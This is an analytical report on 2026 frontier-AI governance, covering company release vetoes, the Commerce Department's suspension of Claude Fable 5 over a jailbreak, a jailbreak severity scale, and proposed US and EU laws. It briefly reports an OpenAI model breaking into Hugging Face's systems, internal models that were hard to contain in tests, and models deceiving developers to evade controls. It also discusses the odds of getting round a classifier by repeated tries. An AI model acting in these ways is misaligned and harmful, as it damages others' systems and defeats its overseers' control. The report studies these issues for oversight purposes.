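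1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend) during training and deployment. It also makes sure they do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

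None of these steps gives anyone the power to stop a release. The board committee comes closest, since it could insist that a company fix a problem before launch, but the accord doesn't require the company to delay the launch.

A company that breaks the voluntary accord on AI standards faces no penalty. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law. Some of them were already doing part of what they promised. The accord is a bigger commitment for Meta and xAI, whose own frameworks name no independent board committee. It also covers training, which a check at release would miss.

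The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" for the board committee to meet by then.

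Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date is set for the auditors to finish. They may also be in place up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check. Each company chooses its own auditor, as European medical device makers choose their notified bodies, but no public authority has to license the AI auditors or can shut down a lenient one.

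### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

This is the clearest case of an AI company withholding a finished model at a commercial cost, but the executives did so by choice. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the technical document published with the model, that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Even the July version of that policy has no threshold for hacking, only for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. An officer who could refuse a release only on those grounds would have had no basis for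 stopping this one.

If the executives had wanted to sell the model, probably no one without a commercial stake could have stopped them. The trustees would have had a direct say only if the case for release had depended heavily on marginal risk. Otherwise they could have acted only through the directors they elect, which would probably have taken longer than launching the model.

### Warnings and dismissals at OpenAI

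Later in 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Duball summarises a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored concerns its staff raised months earlier about the security of its models. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives pressed for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without adequate security checks.

A veto over public release would have come too late, because OpenAI was still testing the model. The Safety and Security Committee oversees development as well as release, so it might have helped by demanding better security for the tests, but someone first had to bring it the warnings. As at Boeing, people who saw a danger needed a way to reach someone with the power to act and less reason to hurry.

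On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

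Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator information it needs. OpenAI still chose METR as one of its on-site assessors the following month.

None of the three could veto a release, and OpenAI could dismiss them without anyone independent agreeing. Their dismissal still affects the company's veto, because a committee of part-time directors depends on employees willing to bring it bad news. Anthropic's policy promises employees more protection. They can report a breach anonymously, and a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must be able to reach a member of the board. At least 200 employees see the complete risk reports, so it would be hard to hide a serious objection from all of them. But Anthropic wrote these protections itself and can change them.

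### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three measures in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

- The company paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the aim was to let safety and security catch up with development.
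- It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making models more powerful.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay in training. He said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

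The pause is a serious step for a company whose income depends on selling access to its models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares nonetheless rose on the news, and describes growing criticism of the company from AI safety researchers and campaigners. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

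Anthropic's executives can end the pause whenever they choose, and nobody outside the company has to agree before releases resume. The company's policy lets them stop releases whenever they see fit, but it did not require this pause. If a competitor launches a better model in January, Anthropic will be losing customers while its own executives decide whether the filters are good enough.

The 14-day wait is the most unusual of the three measures because it applies before a model reaches any customer. Mythos Preview's system card describes a shorter wait, a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before wide use inside Anthropic, which was the company's first such review. Two weeks give staff much more time to find a problem. But if the wait simply runs out, research can begin, just as a new drug could once go on sale if the FDA missed its deadline.

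### Models that stay inside the company

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. According to Axios, both companies have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and were hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The report doesn't establish how common the employees' view is, since "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

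If executives decided to release a model, OpenAI's committee could still refuse. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer could withhold approval, and the trustees could refuse if the decision rested on marginal risk. The US government, which suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June, is the only outside body that has stopped a model so far.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would also bypass every check that begins at release while the companies used the models to write code, run experiments and help build their successors. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and its policy treats sabotage by widely used internal systems as a possible route to catastrophe.

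Under the same policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. If Anthropic started using a model on 1 March and made that determination on 20 March, it could publish the analysis as late as 19 April, after seven weeks of use. By then the model might have written part of the code for the next one.

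## The US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

An order from the US Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 off the market on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released it. No federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so the department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the government would help choose those partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense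 One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*.

The framework applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would therefore not be covered.

The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This wording is narrower than a ban on agencies licensing AI products, which is how Defense One read it. The order creates no new licensing power, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers on 12 June, weeks before the framework was due.

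### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which the company considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending software.

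Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

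On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that his company's researchers had obtained restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Officials spoke to Dario Amodei several times the next day, and he argued that the jailbreak was narrow. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and he had refused (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon*). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

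The department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, but his letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because vetted organisations are easier to control than the general public.

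Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes the letter.

### How an export rule removed the model for everyone

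The Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One rule lets the department require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other, part of a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

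American export rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The letter therefore applied to a Canadian student in Texas and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as well as to a customer in Toronto. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company shut out Americans too.

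It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer sends a question and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights or code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

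The department could reply that a rival laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules on domestic transfers exclude compiled software even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. It also points out that a ban on all foreign nationals fits poorly with a rule about the military intelligence services of particular countries.

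Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never ruled on whether the order was legal.

### The evidence about the jailbreak

The fullest public account comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the company had an obvious interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. According to this account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much less capable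 Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

If the comparison is right, the results Amazon obtained would have given attackers little they didn't already have. But the comparison does not rule out that the same technique could have produced something worse. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. The government has not published test results that would settle the disagreement.

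Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It reported that this blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, at the cost of stopping more harmless coding requests. An attacker can try more than once, however. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be:

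1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent

This probably overstates the danger, because repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason and Anthropic monitors customers for misuse. The company also said the answers that got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic is the only source for the comparison with weaker models, the 99 per cent figure and the opinion of the government's own testers. It wrote that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. If Anthropic described CAISI's view correctly, the department suspended a model whose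 safeguards its own specialists rated highly.

### The case for speed and the objections

Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. A credible report that someone had bypassed them was therefore a good reason to act, as the Center for AI Safety argues. Criminals or foreign spies could have used a serious jailbreak within hours, but Anthropic and the government took more than two weeks to review this one and agree on a remedy. The department could reverse a suspension, while waiting risked irreversible harm, such as a cyberattack on a hospital.

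Officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, which would have strengthened the case considerably. Nolan notes that the basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

The shutdown also took a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the US government to lift it. Foreign customers lost access even though their governments had no say in the decision. A British member of parliament said hospitals had been using Fable 5.

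Critics objected most to the lack of reasons. The letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the security concern. Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide. When the controls ended, the administration did not explain what had made the model safe enough, according to *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026).

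Sexton also doubts that the government would have treated OpenAI the same way, because he considers GPT-5.5 similarly capable. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the suspension. An administration official said other models on the market were less capable than Mythos and so did not pose the same risk. The government did scrutinise a competitor two weeks later, when OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

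Later tests add to the doubts about equal treatment. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI tried to break four models' safeguards under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It failed with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but broke the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. FAR.AI ran the tests after Anthropic had added its new classifier, so they can't show whether the original safeguards were good enough. A weaker model with poor safeguards may also be less dangerous than a stronger one with a small gap in its safeguards, but the government has not published a standard for comparing them.

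Two days before the directive, Anthropic had called for governments to have the power to block risky models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. But it wanted a process set out in law, which several bills in Congress would create. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so a rule that withdrew models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. The officials who spoke to Fox Business, however, complained mainly that Anthropic had responded too slowly and not seriously enough. They may have expected a quick response rather than perfect safeguards, but Anthropic had no written standard from which to learn what was required.

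### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four points:

| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could do the same with existing tools | Speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
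| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

Assessors add up the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at level 0, however easy it is to find or use.

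The draft uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, as an example. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would be serious, but the same result today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

Amazon's finding would score at or near the bottom of the scale if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, and much higher if the jailbreak opened up the model's full abilities, as officials claimed. With a shared scale, both sides would at least have known which question to test first. But capability gain shares a weakness with Anthropic's argument about marginal risk. Both depend on what other tools can do, so a jailbreak's score will fall as public models improve, even if attackers are becoming more dangerous.

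The scale is not yet binding. On 10 November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system that also covers capability gain, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). This suggests the approach is spreading among AI companies, but it does not commit the Commerce Department to anything. Anthropic's draft does not set a level at which a company or a government should withdraw a model.

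### The five questions applied to export controls

If the government does nothing, an American company can release its model. The executive order kept this default, since a developer that offers 30 days of access may release its model afterwards. The letter reversed the default for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which foreign nationals could not use until the department granted a licence or lifted the restriction.

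The burden of proof moved to Anthropic just as quickly, whereas at Davis-Besse it had moved to the regulator. The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 a day after Jassy's warning, and Anthropic then had to satisfy officials without any published criteria. The company also had a strong reason to settle because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) suggests in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale.

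The public knows that Lutnick made the decision, because he signed the letters, but not who judged the evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

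The president could have told Lutnick to reverse the order, and a court could have struck it down. Other departments had less influence. State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licences, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter did not need their formal approval. If Lutnick overrode CAISI's specialists, he left no public record of it. The FDA, by contrast, published Peter Marks's reasons for overruling his reviewers on Elevidys.

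Lutnick also reserved the department's right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the executive order, which makes the voluntary framework harder to refuse. But the bureau could not have used these tools to recall Fable 5 if Anthropic had published its weights.

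## Laws and bills that let a regulator block an AI model

The European Union has a law in force that lets a regulator take a general-purpose AI model off the market. The American states with frontier AI laws require developers to disclose risks but not to get permission. Several bills in Congress would let federal officials block a model, but none had become law by 4 December 2026.

### Laws in force

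The EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, but they must notify it within two weeks if a model meets the Act's test for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

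Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93, it can then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". This is formally a request, but a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to act. It covers models placed on the EU market, so it generally doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

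California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons. The law does not give any official the power to stop the release of a model that is too dangerous.

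New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on transparency and reporting. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York definitions of an incident include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls.

California and New York both considered going further. California's SB 1047 would have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, although he agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal.

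### Approval before release and emergency power

Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but experts disagree about how much. If the law requires approval, the regulator can ask for more tests while the model stays off the market. If the regulator has only an emergency power, it must show that the danger is serious and imminent. The same disagreement then favours release, much as doubt favoured the plant's owner at Davis-Besse.

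Emergency power has advantages too. It doesn't delay models that nobody is worried about, and it can apply to a model that is already on sale or that the developer never intends to sell. A regulator can also have both powers, as the FDA does with medicines.

The main proposals differ most in what happens if officials do nothing:

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | If officials do nothing | Who can stop a model | Grounds |
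|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The model can go on sale | European Commission | Restriction is necessary and appropriate |
| State laws | California's in effect, New York's from January 2027, Illinois's passed | The model can go on sale | Nobody | None |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | The model stays unreleased | A new federal regulator | It has not approved the model |
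| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A model that meets federal standards can go on sale | Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced, since revised | The model can go on sale | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October | The model can go on sale | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk |

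### The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as formalising what the Trump administration already does in practice. The administration's framework is still officially voluntary, so the bill would make approval a legal requirement. The bill would leave much of the checking to private verification organisations, although Schiff had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

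The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed internally or externally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties.

Under the same bill, CAISI could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Aircraft and medicine regulators have no comparable power, because they judge finished designs and don't limit how fast a company improves them.

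The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the evaluators might not start work until September 2028.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) in July. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June draft that also dealt with workers and cybersecurity.

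The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be foreseeable, material, and either present or impending, and it must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

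Suppose the Secretary becomes convinced on 1 March that a model meets this test. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close.
2. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
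3. The provisional order lapses by 15 April at the latest. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must first issue a final order with written findings.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The developer could not go to court until the Secretary issued a final order, except on constitutional grounds. A judge could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Commerce lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days, so under this bill a similar suspension could end before any judge had reviewed the evidence. The developer could also ask the Secretary to lift an order and would get an answer within 14 days.

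Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

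The July bill would not require the Secretary to act. Every frontier developer would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but the Commerce Department would get no new power to demand evidence in an investigation. The department would therefore depend heavily on what developers and their auditors told it.

Trahan has put forward the revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. It keeps private verification and a federal power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

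### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private auditor that the government licenses to check an AI developer's safety work. Under the July bill, only "very large" developers would need one, meaning companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

To get a licence, an IVO would propose its own tests and methods, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find the plan adequate. Developers would have to give the IVO access to staff, systems and unredacted records, including those on internal use.

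The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have two weeks after each report to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have a week to judge whether the fixes were adequate. Within 30 days of the IVO's report, the developer would send the government a summary and publish a redacted version. The model could stay on sale throughout. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, but could not itself stop the model.

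The bill defines adequate safety by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose an IVO estimates that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 20,000 people, and that it will save 50 lives by speeding up medical research. The expected loss is 20 lives, so the model passes:

20,000 × 1/1,000 = 20

If another IVO puts the chance at 1 in 200, the expected loss rises to 100 lives and the model fails. Nobody can yet estimate such chances with much confidence, so two honest auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions.

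### Other proposals

Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The government would have to persuade a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A president would have less influence over a judge than over a cabinet secretary, but the government would need time to prepare a case. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill then before Congress.

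Senator Mark Warner's bill would give the government 45 days' access to a model, compared with up to 30 days in Trump's voluntary framework. Longer testing could reveal more dangers, but access alone doesn't let officials stop a release.

After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

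The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". A narrow emergency power may therefore have a better chance of passing than a licensing system.

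### Objections and the sponsors' replies

#### Delay

A regulator with too few evaluators could hold up useful models for months. Suppose it has three teams, each team needs six weeks per model, and developers submit 40 models a year. The teams can test only 26, so if every model needs approval, the queue grows by 14 models a year. The government could instead let developers release a model if the regulator misses a deadline, but then 14 models a year would come out without a completed test.

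The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework in which CAISI must test models before release but can't block them, because developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing.

The sponsors disagree about how much delay to accept. Maloy argues that developers should "show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used, which puts the burden of proof on them. The FRONTIER Act avoids most delay by letting ordinary releases go ahead. But the Act would also let through a model whose danger nobody had recognised, and an emergency order might come too late to prevent the harm.

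#### Politicised decisions

A president can dismiss a Commerce Secretary, who could use these powers to punish a company the administration dislikes or to protect one it favours. The suspension of Fable 5 had already raised suspicions of this kind. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and would have to consult them, but could ignore their advice.

The bill's main protection against unjustified orders is required documentation. The Secretary would have to state in each order what the developer must do to get it lifted, and send Congress a copy within three days. If the department had published testing methods, it would have to apply them before making the finding behind a final order. The public would see final orders, with some redactions, but not provisional ones. These rules would make an unjustified order easier to expose, though a company could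 still lose weeks of sales before that happened.

The July bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might not have prevented the Fable 5 directive, because the Commerce Department could have argued that it was acting on a different legal ground, controlling exports to protect national security.

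Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency authority as "targeted", for serious, immediate dangers. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), also promises due process. But officials would have more discretion under the SAFE AI Act than under FRONTIER because they would also set the safety standards.

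#### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

If developers choose and pay their IVOs, they may look for lenient ones, as medical device makers could with notified bodies. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that AI moves too fast for fixed rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he calls instead for a "competitive market of independent verifiers" that are accountable for real-world outcomes.

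Competition among auditors could improve their methods. The July bill relies on licensing to keep lenient auditors out. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the auditor had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry.

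The bill would also weaken accountability by letting victims of a catastrophe sue an IVO only over death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A merely careless auditor would risk little except losing its licence. Some protection may be necessary, since few auditors could afford insurance against a billion-dollar disaster, but accountability would then depend almost entirely on how willing the Under Secretary is to revoke licences. The SAFE AI Act would avoid the payment problem by using government evaluators, if the government could hire enough of them.

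#### Overriding state law

The June draft would have overridden many state laws on AI development. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that Congress should not pass the draft, but that a similar bill with "narrower preemption" and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

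The July version would have overridden state requirements on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of existing state laws. It would also have barred states from requiring developers to get an outside certificate or approval before release. Scott Peters, a Democratic supporter, defended the bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congressman Obernolte) as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". One set of rules would save developers from filing similar reports in several states, but a state could no longer strengthen its own rules if federal officials enforced theirs weakly.

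In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to keep stronger state laws and called for binding safety standards set by the government. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the coalition's letter (ARI, 2026). By December, the sponsors of all three main bills had agreed to keep stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". The revised FRONTIER Act still lacks the binding standards the coalition requested.

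## Whether an AI launch veto can work without agreed acceptance criteria

A developer that knows the acceptance criteria can design its product to meet them and stop testing once it does. Without criteria, the developer has to guess what will satisfy the reviewer and may spend months on the wrong experiment. Drug companies reduce this risk by talking to the FDA before phase 3 trials.

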